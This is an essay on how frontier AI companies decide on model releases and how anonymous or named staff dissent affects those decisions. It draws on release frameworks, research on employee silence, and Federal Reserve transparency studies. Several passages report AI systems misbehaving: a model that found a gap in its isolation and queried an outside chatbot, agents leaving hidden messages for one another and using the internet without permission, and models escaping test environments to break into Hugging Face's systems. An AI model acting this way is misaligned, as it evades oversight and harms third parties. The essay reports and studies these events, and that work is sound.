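# Anonymous and named dissent in AI companies' decisions to release models

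## How AI companies decide to release a model, and where staff can object

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each time one of them finishes a new model, it must decide whether to release it, delay it, restrict it to certain users or uses, or withhold it. Letting the company's own staff use the model widely is also a release decision, because a model with access to internal systems can do harm before any customer uses it.

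The employees who trained and tested a model often know its faults better than the executives who decide whether to release it. Some of them may think a release is unsafe or premature, but their disagreement counts as dissent only if they express it. Companies can bring dissent to the executives in several ways, from anonymous surveys to open argument in a meeting, and it is far from clear which of these changes what the company does. The effect of an objection depends largely on when in the process it arrives and who hears it.

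### From finished training to launch

OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A Japanese news report on the post, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes a safety review of the model and its safeguards between stages. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or decide not to release the model.

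Capability tests are the first large piece of evidence in a release decision. The most important ones concern severe harm, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct the model or shut it down. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, severe harm includes a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI sets tiers of capability for each kind of risk, then runs automated tests as a rough measure of whether the model has reached a new tier. Some of these tests can help rule out a tier, but none proves that the model has reached it, so OpenAI adds evidence from outside experts and longer trials before making what it calls a "holistic judgment". It also treats a single round of testing as a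 lower bound on what the model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities.

An employee can object at this stage that the tests were too weak or too short, or that managers interpreted the results too favorably. Competent people can disagree about the same scores because interpreting them takes judgment. Much honest dissent probably starts here.

Before release, red teams also attack or probe the model to find what can go wrong, for instance by trying to talk it out of its refusals. Their objections have an advantage over most others because a red-teamer can show an attack that works, and the argument is then about whether the company must fix it before launch. Some of this work goes to outsiders. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents third-party assessments as a protection against blind spots. A year later, OpenAI's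 *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess the company's models and safeguards from inside, under protocols that cover dispute resolution and discussions with employees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that his company has also begun working with embedded evaluators, and proposed that such evaluators have employee-like access. Embedded evaluators may give worried employees someone other than a manager to talk to.

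The company then adds safeguards, including filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring of what the model does, and limits on who may use it. The test results largely determine how strong these must be. In *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026), OpenAI rated its model Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating. OpenAI judged that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could find new security flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without a human directing every stage. The rating required OpenAI to put stronger safeguards in place. A dispute over a rating is therefore also about how much work remains before launch, so people on both sides have a reason besides accuracy to care about the outcome. Staff who build the safeguards can object on narrower grounds, for example that a filter performs worse in the finished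 product than it did in the test.

Employees get the model before the public does. In this second stage, OpenAI moves the model out of its isolated research environment and gives it access to the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI regards the step as a major change in risk, 日本時事新聞 reports. The company first tests for particular failures, such as bypassing security restrictions, and replays records of real work in Codex, its coding tool, to see how the new model tends to behave. Anthropic has a comparable step, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the review before internal deployment.

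Internal use matters for dissent because it is itself a release, which outsiders can hardly see, and because it puts the model in front of many employees who had no part in testing it. More people therefore have something to object to as the public launch approaches. OpenAI reviews the monitoring alerts from this stage before it releases a model, and it runs further safety tests, with outside testing for its most capable models.

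The company then has to write down why the remaining risk is acceptable. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI documents its justification and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification "may no longer hold". Anthropic writes Risk Reports under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP, 2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. Internal experts draft the report, and the company then solicits "comprehensive internal feedback" on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence.

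Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each new model. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks, but the RSP calls for staff feedback only on the Risk Report. Anthropic may well ask staff about the separate analysis too, but it has not committed to doing so. An employee who wants to contest a particular launch may therefore find that the formal comment round was two months ago or will be next month.

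Approval and launch follow the written assessment. An employee who objects after launch is too late to prevent that release but can still affect what the company does next. Under OpenAI's disclosure policy, any employee can propose that the company make a safety incident public, and an internal safety group settles any disagreement about publishing.

Staff can also object before any of these steps. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the phase in which a model learns by trial and feedback. If OpenAI makes that a firm rule, staff will have a document to dispute while the model is still in training and before anyone has announced a launch date.

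### Who decides

At OpenAI, the people who assess a release do not make the decision. Under the April 2025 version of the company's *Preparedness Framework*, staff write a Capabilities Report on whether the model has crossed a danger threshold and a Safeguards Report on how well the protections work. The internal Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews both reports and assesses the remaining risk. According to OpenAI's announcement of this version, the group then recommends to leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI nonprofit's board oversees these decisions and can delay or halt a release. In 2024, the committee reviewed the criteria and test results that OpenAI had used to judge whether its o1 model was fit for launch.

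Later documents have added to this structure without replacing it. When OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, it described the *Preparedness Framework* as still "the foundation" of its approach. The newer framework gives the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides the models in the European Union, oversight of severe risks for EU purposes. It sets out the conditions under which a model may go ahead, and refers readers to an appendix of the older framework for details of who governs deployment. Under the November 2026 scheme, the SAG may examine the decisions at each stage and the SSC oversees them. The word "may" is weaker than ideal for a safety process because it leaves open which decisions the SAG will examine.

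An OpenAI tester who objects to a release therefore has to persuade the SAG, or at least get the objection into the reports it reads, and the SAG then has to persuade management. The objection can lose force at either step. Who writes the reports also matters, but public accounts of this conflict. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models, in July 2026. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

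Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is a member of staff who carries out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and approves relevant development and deployment decisions. The RSO and the chief executive receive the Risk Report together with the internal feedback, and they make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to deploy. They then send their decision, the report and the feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects a majority of the board. These two bodies ordinarily learn of the decision only after it has been made. The RSP has no rule for what happens if the RSO and the chief executive disagree.

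The one exception concerns what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that its model is acceptable because other companies' systems already impose much of the same danger and its own adds relatively little. If this argument "plays a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. Requiring further approval is sensible here, because "our competitors are doing it anyway" could justify almost any release. But someone has to judge whether the argument played a major role, and the duties of the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) include judgment calls on how to interpret the policy. The RSO is one of the two people whose approval would otherwise be final, and so has a say in whether further approval is needed. An employee who thinks a release relies on the competitor argument has good reason to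 say so early and in writing.

These rules come from version 3.4 of the RSP, in force since July 8, 2026, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on December 2. At least 200 employees see the final Risk Report without redactions, so they can check its reasoning better than outsiders can. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes the new reports as valuable for transparency but says they "still largely rely on self-reporting".

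The other large developers are harder to compare on who decides whether to release a model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares policies from developers including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, lists accountability as a recurring element and describes it as an intention to have internal and external oversight of the policy. Either a committee with the power to stop a launch or a single executive who reads a summary would satisfy that element, so it does not identify who decides. A policy answers that question only if it gives a specific person or body authority over a particular release.

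### Anonymous, confidential and named dissent

An objection is anonymous if nobody who receives it can tell who made it. It is confidential if a trusted recipient knows who made it but the decision-makers do not. It is named, or attributed, if the decision-makers know who made it.

An unsigned objection may not be anonymous in this sense, because its content can reveal who wrote it. If three people ran the biological-weapons tests and an unsigned comment describes an unreported flaw in them, the reader can narrow the author down to those three and can probably guess which one. Confidential dissent requires the objector to trust somebody, but that person can ask follow-up questions and assure the deciders that the objector knows the subject. A single channel can accept both anonymous and named reports, as Anthropic's does for staff reporting possible breaches of the RSP.

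Dissent can also be either authentic or designated. An authentic dissenter objects because they believe the proposal is wrong. A designated dissenter is a person or team the company has appointed to argue against the proposal, whatever they privately believe.

A company can combine these possibilities into a handful of mechanisms:

- In an anonymous survey, the company asks staff before a release whether they think the model is ready, and gives the deciders the totals and comments.
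- A reporting line lets an employee take a specific concern, anonymously or in confidence, to someone outside their own chain of command.
- A designated dissenter makes the case against release so that nobody has to volunteer for it.
- A sign-off is a required approval from a tester or reviewer, without which the release should not go ahead, though someone senior may be able to overrule a refusal.
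- In open debate, staff argue about the release under their own names before the decision.
- With a recorded dissent, the objection goes into the file on the decision and somebody has to answer it.

The last of these can accompany any of the others, and companies can run several at once.

### What counts as changing a decision

Dissent changes a decision if it causes the company to stop, delay or restrict a release, or to add safeguards. It also changes a decision if it leads a decision-maker to alter their stated reasons on the record. For example, an executive might approve a launch over an objection but write that the cyber tests were inconclusive, and that the company will withdraw the model if a certain kind of attack appears. The launch date stays the same, but the executive has accepted a new condition that colleagues can hold them to. OpenAI's written justifications would be a natural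 place to record this, since they already list conditions under which they might fail.

Employees feeling heard, more reports and a courteous reply from the chief executive do not meet this standard, though all three may be good.

It is hard to show that a company delayed or restricted a model because of dissent, since companies do both for many other reasons. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development. Outsiders cannot tell from that reason whether staff objections played any part. The cause was clearer, and it was not dissent, when OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026. According to 日本時事新聞, an automated monitor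 had caught a model that had found a gap in its isolation and was sending questions to an outside chatbot.

To judge whether a mechanism for objecting changed a release decision, researchers would want to know what the company planned before the objection, what the objector said and when, and what the company then did differently. Public records seldom contain all of this. A changed decision is also not necessarily a better one, since an objector can be wrong and a company can needlessly delay a safe and useful model.

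## Finding out where objections are lost

When a company releases a model that some of its staff thought unsafe, their objection may have failed at one of three points. The person who saw the problem may have said nothing. They may have told someone, but the objection never reached anyone with power over the release. Or the decision-makers may have received the objection and released the model anyway.

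A company should find out where objections are being lost before it chooses a mechanism for dissent. An anonymous survey may draw out employees who are afraid to speak, but it does little if executives already know about the objection and have decided that the launch date matters more. If executives weigh an objection and conclude from the evidence that it is mistaken, the objection hasn't been lost and the process has worked, even if the objector remains unhappy.

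### When the person who sees the problem says nothing

Employees often keep quiet about problems at work. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees about whether they raised concerns with the people above them. The employees were part-time MBA students at a large urban university and worked in fields such as consulting, financial services and advertising. According to Psych Safety's summary of the study, 34 of them (85 percent) had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought important. Only about half said they generally felt comfortable speaking up.

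The 85 percent counts everyone who had kept quiet at least once, so it does not measure how many concerns go unspoken. The sample was also small, and people studying for an MBA may be unusually careful about their careers. AI researchers may be more outspoken because many could quickly find another job. What people kept back, and why, probably applies to AI companies better than the percentage does.

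The interviewees most often withheld doubts about the competence or performance of a colleague or supervisor (37.5 percent). An objection to a release often involves such a doubt. An employee who tells executives that the biological-weapons tests were too weak is also saying that whoever designed them did a poor job.

Milliken and colleagues reported that interviewees' most common reason for staying silent was fear of being seen negatively, which would damage relationships they valued. The belief that speaking up would make no difference came third, according to a *Harvard Business Review* excerpt on NYU Stern's page about the research. One employee thought a comment was "unlikely to change anything".

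Testers may keep an objection to themselves because they are afraid or because they think raising it is pointless. An executive hears nothing in either case, but anonymity addresses only the fear. A tester who fears a manager's reaction may write down an objection if nobody can tell who wrote it, though experiments are needed to show how much difference this makes. A tester who thinks the launch will go ahead regardless has little reason to object, even anonymously. Evidence that an earlier objection changed a release would be more likely to persuade them.

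The two can also reinforce each other. Milliken and colleagues proposed that the social consequences of speaking up can take away an employee's ability to influence the organization. Colleagues may listen less to someone who has gained a reputation for negativity. An employee may then reasonably save their credibility for a more important issue, and if many employees do this, the company may hear very few objections.

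Employees have reason to fear a bad reaction when they object. In *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up*, Burris (2012) found that managers rated employees who challenged existing practice as worse performers than those who spoke up in support of it, and were less willing to endorse the challengers' ideas. Anonymity protects the objector's performance rating, but it does not make the challenge more welcome. Staff at AI companies can also look to recent events, such as OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers for a "breach of trust", reported in Associated Press' *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026).

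Employees in low positions are more likely to stay silent. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up* reports that Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan found that a sense of powerlessness plays a key role in silence, based on a laboratory experiment and surveys of healthcare workers and of employees across many industries. Powerlessness had a significantly smaller effect among employees who regarded their supervisor as open to input, according to IEDP's *Why Don’t Employees Speak-Up?*. Some teams in a company can therefore speak up more than others under the same formal rules. If all the objections to a release come from one team, its manager may just be better at inviting them than other managers.

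Sometimes employees stay silent without weighing the risks at all. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, studied beliefs about speaking up that people take for granted and seldom test. They began with interviews at a large corporation, where employees hesitated to offer even suggestions meant to help the company, and then used surveys to check whether the same beliefs existed more widely. Across four studies they identified five beliefs that helped to explain silence. A blog summary, *Implicit voice theories* (2012), lists them, and each has an obvious counterpart before a model release:

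- The boss identifies with the current way of doing things and will take criticism of it personally. The head of testing may have designed the tests.
- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
- You should not go around your boss, even if your boss is the person who wants to launch.
- You should not embarrass your boss, which rules out raising a new problem in the launch meeting.
- Speaking up will hurt your career.

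The belief that an objection needs solid data may do the most harm here. A red-teamer with a working attack has that data, but a tester who thinks the trials were too short doesn't, because the missing data are the whole complaint. With almost no effort, a company could tell staff that "we don't know enough yet" is an acceptable objection. Anonymity helps mainly with the belief that speaking up hurts careers, and perhaps with the belief about embarrassing the boss.

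These beliefs also make silence harder to detect. Detert and Edmondson found that people who are reluctant to speak up sometimes feel that it would be inappropriate, rather than feeling sharp fear. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes their explanation that speaking up "seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place". Employees who feel this way may honestly say in a survey that they are not afraid to speak up, and still not do it. A better question is whether they held back anything about the last release that they thought the executives should know.

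### When the message never reaches a decision-maker

An employee can speak up promptly and still tell only people who cannot stop a release. In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI noticed an AI agent, a model carrying out a task by itself, leaving messages where other agents could read them. The team also saw agents using the internet without permission. In early July, related activity caused an outage. The leaders who handled it did not know about the agents' message board or understand why it mattered, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Their staff repaired the damage and testing resumed. Later that month, OpenAI's models escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and of others.

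There was another chance in between. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and that the staff on call traced it to the agents' message board and decided the test did not need to stop. This warning did reach people who could respond, but they may not have known what the other team had seen a month earlier.

OpenAI has not said that anyone on the May team argued for stopping the tests, so this may not have been a lost objection. But anyone who objected would have had to raise the concern within the same organization, and OpenAI concluded that weaknesses in how it escalated early warning signs had contributed to the incident. It promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. For the most severe automated alerts, the company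 now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a good rule because a junior employee no longer has to persuade anyone before the activity stops. However, OpenAI has announced no equivalent for an employee who thinks a model is not ready.

An official channel can also delay a message. In September 2026, researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, a security nonprofit, reported a serious flaw in ChatGPT through OpenAI's official program for such reports. Patrick Wardle, an analyst there, said the report made no progress until he contacted friends at OpenAI and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, who all responded promptly, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026). Wardle is an outsider and his report concerned a software bug, but a company can check for the same problem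 with concerns raised by its own staff. If a concern sits in the official channel for weeks and a message to a friend gets it fixed, the channel is at fault. It will fail most often for new employees, who have fewer friends at the company to write to.

A message can also lose its meaning as people pass it on, even if everyone involved can truthfully say they reported the concern. At OpenAI, where the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) sits between testers and leadership, a tester might write that a cyberattack trial was too short to support any conclusion, and the executives might read that "some uncertainty remains".

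### When the decision-makers hear it and carry on

Months before the Hugging Face incident, two OpenAI employees e-mailed top executives because they worried that the company was not monitoring its newest models well enough during testing to gauge how advanced they were or keep them secure. The New York Times based its article *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) on messages it saw. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to 凤凰网, which retold the Times story in Chinese, the employees said the company took no extra security measures in response.

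The employees objected under their own names to people who could have acted, and their objection still failed, so neither anonymity nor another reporting line would have solved the problem. The newspaper's word "ignored" isn't quite right, since the executives replied. But their reported reply addressed the schedule rather than whether the monitoring was good enough. An executive who thought it was could have explained why, and the employees could then have disputed the explanation.

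The public knows about this exchange only from the employees and the messages the Times saw, and the executives may have had other reasons. Still, the warning looks well founded. OpenAI had software that read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on the tests that led to the incident. OpenAI later estimated that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had improved the software using lessons from the incident. It is unclear whether the two employees had this software in mind.

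OpenAI now requires this monitoring in all tests where its more capable models can use tools. The e-mails had suggested that the company tighten monitoring during testing, but the incident seems to have caused the change, and the e-mails had no effect that outsiders can see.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Times that the company is committed to security and takes every report or concern seriously. He said it has internal channels for raising concerns, is improving its practices but needs to move faster, and has slowed some AI development while it strengthens security in research and testing. This fairly describes what OpenAI did after the incident. But having internal channels does not answer the complaint, because these employees had already reached the executives.

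The two employees also said that staff had raised similar worries for months and that the company had either disregarded them or acted too slowly. Some staff had raised security concerns with top leaders and the board even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, according to five people cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). These staff argued, for example, that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many unrelated projects. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. These warnings were about protecting the company's secrets, not about releasing a model, but they competed with the same priority. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

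OpenAI disputes this account. A spokeswoman, Elana Widmann, told reporters that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the program "doing its job". One person told AsiaOne that a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August 2026. Years of complaints may have contributed to that decision, but the Hugging Face breach the month before would have been reason enough.

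None of this shows how often executives disregard objections, because people whose warnings succeeded have little reason to call a journalist. At least one warning appears to have succeeded. 凤凰网 reports that on September 28, the day before the Times published its story, OpenAI announced that it would not release its model GPT-6.1 Astra because researchers had raised safety concerns. It is not clear whether those researchers were employees or how they objected. Executives may also have been much more willing to listen after a summer of incidents than they were in the spring.

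### Telling the failures apart

A company that receives no objections to a release cannot tell whether its staff agree or have kept quiet unless it asks them. The table separates staff who keep quiet out of fear from those who think objecting is futile, because the two problems have different remedies.

| What went wrong | Signs | Questions to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Staff were afraid | Employees criticize the release in private and say nothing in meetings. Serious concerns first come out when people leave. | Would you have raised this if nobody could tell it was you? What did you think would happen? |
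| Staff thought it pointless | Employees discuss the problem openly among themselves but do not report it. People who used to object have stopped. | Can you name an objection that changed a release? |
| The message did not arrive | Testers are sure that "everyone knew", and the executives are surprised. Concerns move faster through friends than through the official channel. | Whom did you tell, in what words, and what did that person pass on? |
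| Decision-makers did not act | Executives can describe the objection. Their replies are about the schedule. The same objection comes back at the next launch. | What did you answer, and what evidence would have made you delay? |

The most direct way to use these questions is to pick a problem that appeared after a release and find out who knew about it beforehand, whom they told, and what that person did. Someone outside the release team should do the interviews and compare people's memories with the messages they sent at the time, since people can sincerely disagree about whether a concern was raised. The company should also trace the objections to a release that went well. If it studies only its failures, every warning will look wise in hindsight, and it won't learn how many warnings were wrong.

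Several things may have gone wrong at once. At OpenAI in 2026, one team's observations did not reach the leaders who needed them, while two employees' e-mails reached executives who kept to the schedule. In that situation, it makes sense to start with the executives. Better channels would bring them more objections, but if they give the same reply to each one, employees will notice and fewer will write.

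## What changes when the objector's name is removed

An unsigned objection is easier for a frightened tester to write, but the executive who reads it knows less about its source. The executive can't tell whether the writer ran the cyberattack tests or only heard about them, whether six similar comments came from six people or one, or whether the writer is feuding with the team that built the safeguards. If the comment is unclear, there may be nobody to ask. The writer also can't correct someone in the launch meeting who wrongly says the team fixed the problem.

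Removing the objector's name makes people more willing to speak, but it also makes what they say harder to weigh, question and follow up. Experiments measure the first effect fairly well but the second badly, because the groups they study seldom have to convince a skeptical executive who wasn't in the room.

### Anonymous groups criticize more

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch studied group pressure by asking subjects which of three lines matched a fourth, after several accomplices had all given the same wrong answer aloud. Subjects went along with the wrong answer about a third of the time. In one variant, subjects heard the others but wrote their own answers privately, and they conformed much less often. Asch still knew who had written each answer, so hiding the answers from the group was enough to reduce conformity. However, his subjects could see which line was right, while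 a tester with an ambiguous biology result can't be as certain and may sincerely defer to colleagues even in private.

Later researchers studied anonymity with meeting software called a group decision support system (GDSS). Each member sits at a terminal, often in the same room as the others, and types ideas and comments that appear on shared screens. The experimenter can show or hide the names without changing the rest of the meeting.

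In *Effects of Anonymity and Evaluative Tone on Idea Generation in Computer-Mediated Groups*, Connolly, Jessup and Valacich (1990) compared named and anonymous groups, each with an accomplice who typed either supportive or critical comments. Anonymous groups with a critical accomplice produced the most original solutions and the most comments. Named groups with a supportive accomplice produced the fewest of both, yet they were the most satisfied and rated themselves the most effective. A company that chooses a dissent process by asking staff which one they enjoyed could easily choose the less productive one.

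The average quality of a solution was the same in all conditions, so the anonymous groups had more good ideas and more bad ones to sort through. *The effects of anonymity on GDSS group process with an idea-generating task*, by Jessup, Connolly and Galegher, reports a related experiment in which anonymous members were more critical and probing, but also more likely to build on other people's ideas.

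Postmes and Lea (2000), in *Social processes and group decision making*, combined 12 such studies, with 1,432 participants in 332 groups. They expressed each effect of anonymity as a correlation, where 0.1 is small, 0.3 is medium and 0.5 is large. Anonymity had a correlation of 0.51 with the number of critical remarks, 0.17 with the total number of comments, 0.12 with original solutions (which could be chance) and −0.02 with decision quality.

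Anonymous groups criticized much more but did not make better decisions. The result for decision quality comes from eight studies, and its 95 percent confidence interval, −0.14 to 0.12, is consistent with a small benefit or harm but not a large one. In the three studies that measured perceived effectiveness, participants rated the software as less effective when it hid their names.

This seriously challenges the assumption that more criticism leads to better decisions, but it is a weak test of the case that matters most before a release, in which one person knows a fact that would settle the question. The groups consisted mostly of people who had just met and who worked together for 30 or 40 minutes. Nobody's promotion was at stake, so people had much less to fear than an employee who contradicts a vice president. Many of the tasks were brainstorming exercises, in which no single member held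 a decisive fact. A group that learns from a tester that half of the safety trials crashed may decide very differently.

The increase in criticism also varied a lot between studies, and the reason may matter to companies with remote staff. In one experiment, anonymity made people more critical when they sat close together and less critical when they were apart. Postmes and Lea concluded that the same pattern explained much of the variation between studies. (One passage of their paper describes the two sets of studies the other way round, but their table matches their conclusion.) This is tentative because there were only seven comparisons, but it makes some sense, since people who never see their colleagues may already feel less pressure from them.

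Older research had found that groups using this software made better decisions than groups that simply talked. Postmes and Lea suggest that, if anonymity wasn't the reason, the groups may have gained from typing at the same time, so nobody had to wait for a turn, or from the structure the software gave the meeting. A company can get both benefits with names attached by having everyone write down their view of a release before anyone discusses it.

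Postmes and Lea also doubt that anonymity frees people from the group's influence. An earlier review of 60 studies, on which Postmes had worked, found no evidence that anonymous people disregard social norms, and some evidence that the group influences them more. On this view, how people use anonymity depends on what their group approves of. Staff who see their company as the first to ship may write unsigned comments in favor of shipping. If that is right, an anonymous channel will work best where people already regard criticism as part of the job.

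### What readers lose

*Anonymity and consensus in computer-supported group decision making* (2000) compared anonymous and named groups that had to reach agreement in a laboratory. Anonymity removed some of the usual means of persuasion and made the discussion harder to coordinate. The anonymous groups compensated by writing more persuasive messages and doing more to manage the discussion, and they found ways to label one another. They reached consensus about as often as the named groups.

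Readers who don't need to know who wrote a comment may still need to know whether the same person wrote the previous one. A company could give each anonymous writer a random number, which would let readers follow an argument and count the people making it.

People may hold back even when a number replaces their name, because readers can connect all the comments under that number, and one comment might reveal who wrote the others. One study in Postmes and Lea's review compared comments labelled only with a terminal number (the "named" condition) with unlabelled comments. Anonymity affected the number of ideas more in this study than in any other in the review, but the result was close to being an outlier, so it would be unwise to rely on it heavily.

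These groups also discussed their problem live, and anyone could type a question and get an answer. A company can't question the writer of an unsigned comment after a survey has closed. The laboratory results therefore probably understate how much a company loses when it can't follow up.

### Experts who want to look competent

The people on a release panel are senior, know one another well, and can often guess who wrote what. The main practical question for them is therefore who outside the room should learn how each member voted, rather than whether to remove names altogether. Economists have studied this question in committees of experts with "career concerns", meaning that a member's future depends partly on how competent an observer believes them to be. The observer might be a chief executive, a future employer or the public.

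The observer can't see competence directly, so they infer it from what members do. Competent members are usually right, so they usually agree with one another. If two members disagree in public, at least one of them is wrong, and the observer may think less of both. Members can avoid this by settling their differences in private and agreeing in public. In *On Committees of Experts*, Visser and Swank (2007) showed mathematically that experts who care about seeming well informed will present such a united front, even though they also care about making a good decision. Visser and Swank also found that members may manipulate the information they share if their preferences differ greatly from those of the member with the decisive vote.

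By this argument, an executive who sees a unanimous recommendation to launch learns little about how much the panel disagreed.

Levy (2007) reached a rather different result in *Decision Making in Committees*. In Levy's model, members whose individual votes stay secret go along with any existing bias. If a reform needs a supermajority, for example, they vote against it more often, so committees with public votes accept more reforms. Members who vote publicly gain by departing from what people expect, because doing so makes them look knowledgeable. Levy also found that secrecy may still lead to better decisions under the right voting rule.

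In Visser and Swank's model, experts talk before they vote and don't know how good their own judgment is, while in Levy's they vote without talking and do know. A release panel talks, and its members probably know roughly which subjects they understand. Neither model fits it exactly, so a company can't decide from theory alone whether to hide the votes.

### The Federal Reserve after 1993

The best evidence from a real committee comes from an accident of record-keeping. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets interest rates in the United States. Its members are the seven governors of the Federal Reserve and the presidents of its 12 regional banks. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that the staff had kept typed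 transcripts all along. The Fed soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay.

Researchers can compare what the members said when they thought their words would stay private with what they said once they knew the public would read them. Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) found that committee members became more reluctant to voice dissent. A 2004 version of the paper reported that this applied to both the current interest rate and the committee's stated leaning about future rates.

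*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) uses software to analyze the transcripts from four years before the change to four years after it. After the change, in the part of the meeting where members debate policy, the average member spoke 30 percent more words and cited 45 percent more numbers, but made 16 percent fewer separate statements and asked 29 percent fewer questions. Members seem to have argued less with one another and read out more prepared remarks. Some of the drop in statements may be due to editing, because the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993 and may have removed short interjections.

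On average, Hansen and colleagues' measure of dissent hardly changed, which seems to conflict with Meade and Stasavage's result. But other things changed at the Fed in those years, so they also compared newer members with more experienced ones. Newer members have more reason to worry about their reputations because outsiders know less about them. After the change, they used less dissenting language in the policy debate than their experienced colleagues, interjected less and stuck to fewer topics. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, had described the same pressure years earlier, saying that a young president with "a family to feed" opposes the governors more moderately.

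The newer members also seem to have prepared better. In the discussion of the economy, which comes before the policy debate, they cited more data and covered more topics. Their colleagues, Greenspan in particular, became more likely to take up the topics they raised. Hansen and colleagues concluded that better preparation probably helped at least as much as conformity hurt. Members can take up a topic without changing their decision, so this is only indirect evidence of influence.

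Researchers have since tried to measure whether the recommendations themselves improved. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) extended the analysis from the 72 meetings Meade and Stasavage studied to 347, held between 1970 and 2008. Before the change, governors disagreed with the chair's proposal 29 percent of the time. Afterward, the rate fell by about ten percentage points for governors and four for regional presidents, after adjusting for economic conditions.

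Yet they estimate that when members expected the public to read their words, they were more likely to recommend the right policy in recessions, less likely in booms, and more likely overall. They attribute this mainly to members playing down their personal leanings toward high or low rates in order to appear competent and unbiased. Some of the dissent that disappeared may therefore have been habit or prejudice that the committee was better off without. The estimate depends on a statistical model that infers which policy was right, so it deserves less confidence than the finding that disagreement fell. Still, it is a reason for caution about judging a release process by counting objections.

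Iaryczower and colleagues also found that 22 percent of members' spoken recommendations differed from the final decision, compared with 7 percent of formal votes. Most disagreement disappeared between the discussion and the vote, so a company that records only its panel's votes would probably miss most of the panel's disagreement.

Members have a reason to withhold their objections at that point. *How Monetary Policy Is Made* (Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues, 2026) found that members who dissent have significantly less influence over policy in later meetings. Milliken and colleagues described a similar loss of influence among ordinary employees who gained a reputation for negativity. Named dissent therefore has a drawback even for people whose jobs are very secure.

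### A laboratory committee under observation

Researchers can only estimate which of the Fed's decisions were right. In *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, Fehrler and Hughes (2016) ran a committee experiment in which they knew the right answer. They recruited 132 students in Zurich and put them in groups of three, with two voters and one observer. In each round, a computer chose a blue or a red jar with equal probability, and the voters had to say which. On average, one voter in four learned the color for certain. The others saw one ball from a jar in which 11 of the 20 balls had the right color, so their information was barely better than a coin toss.

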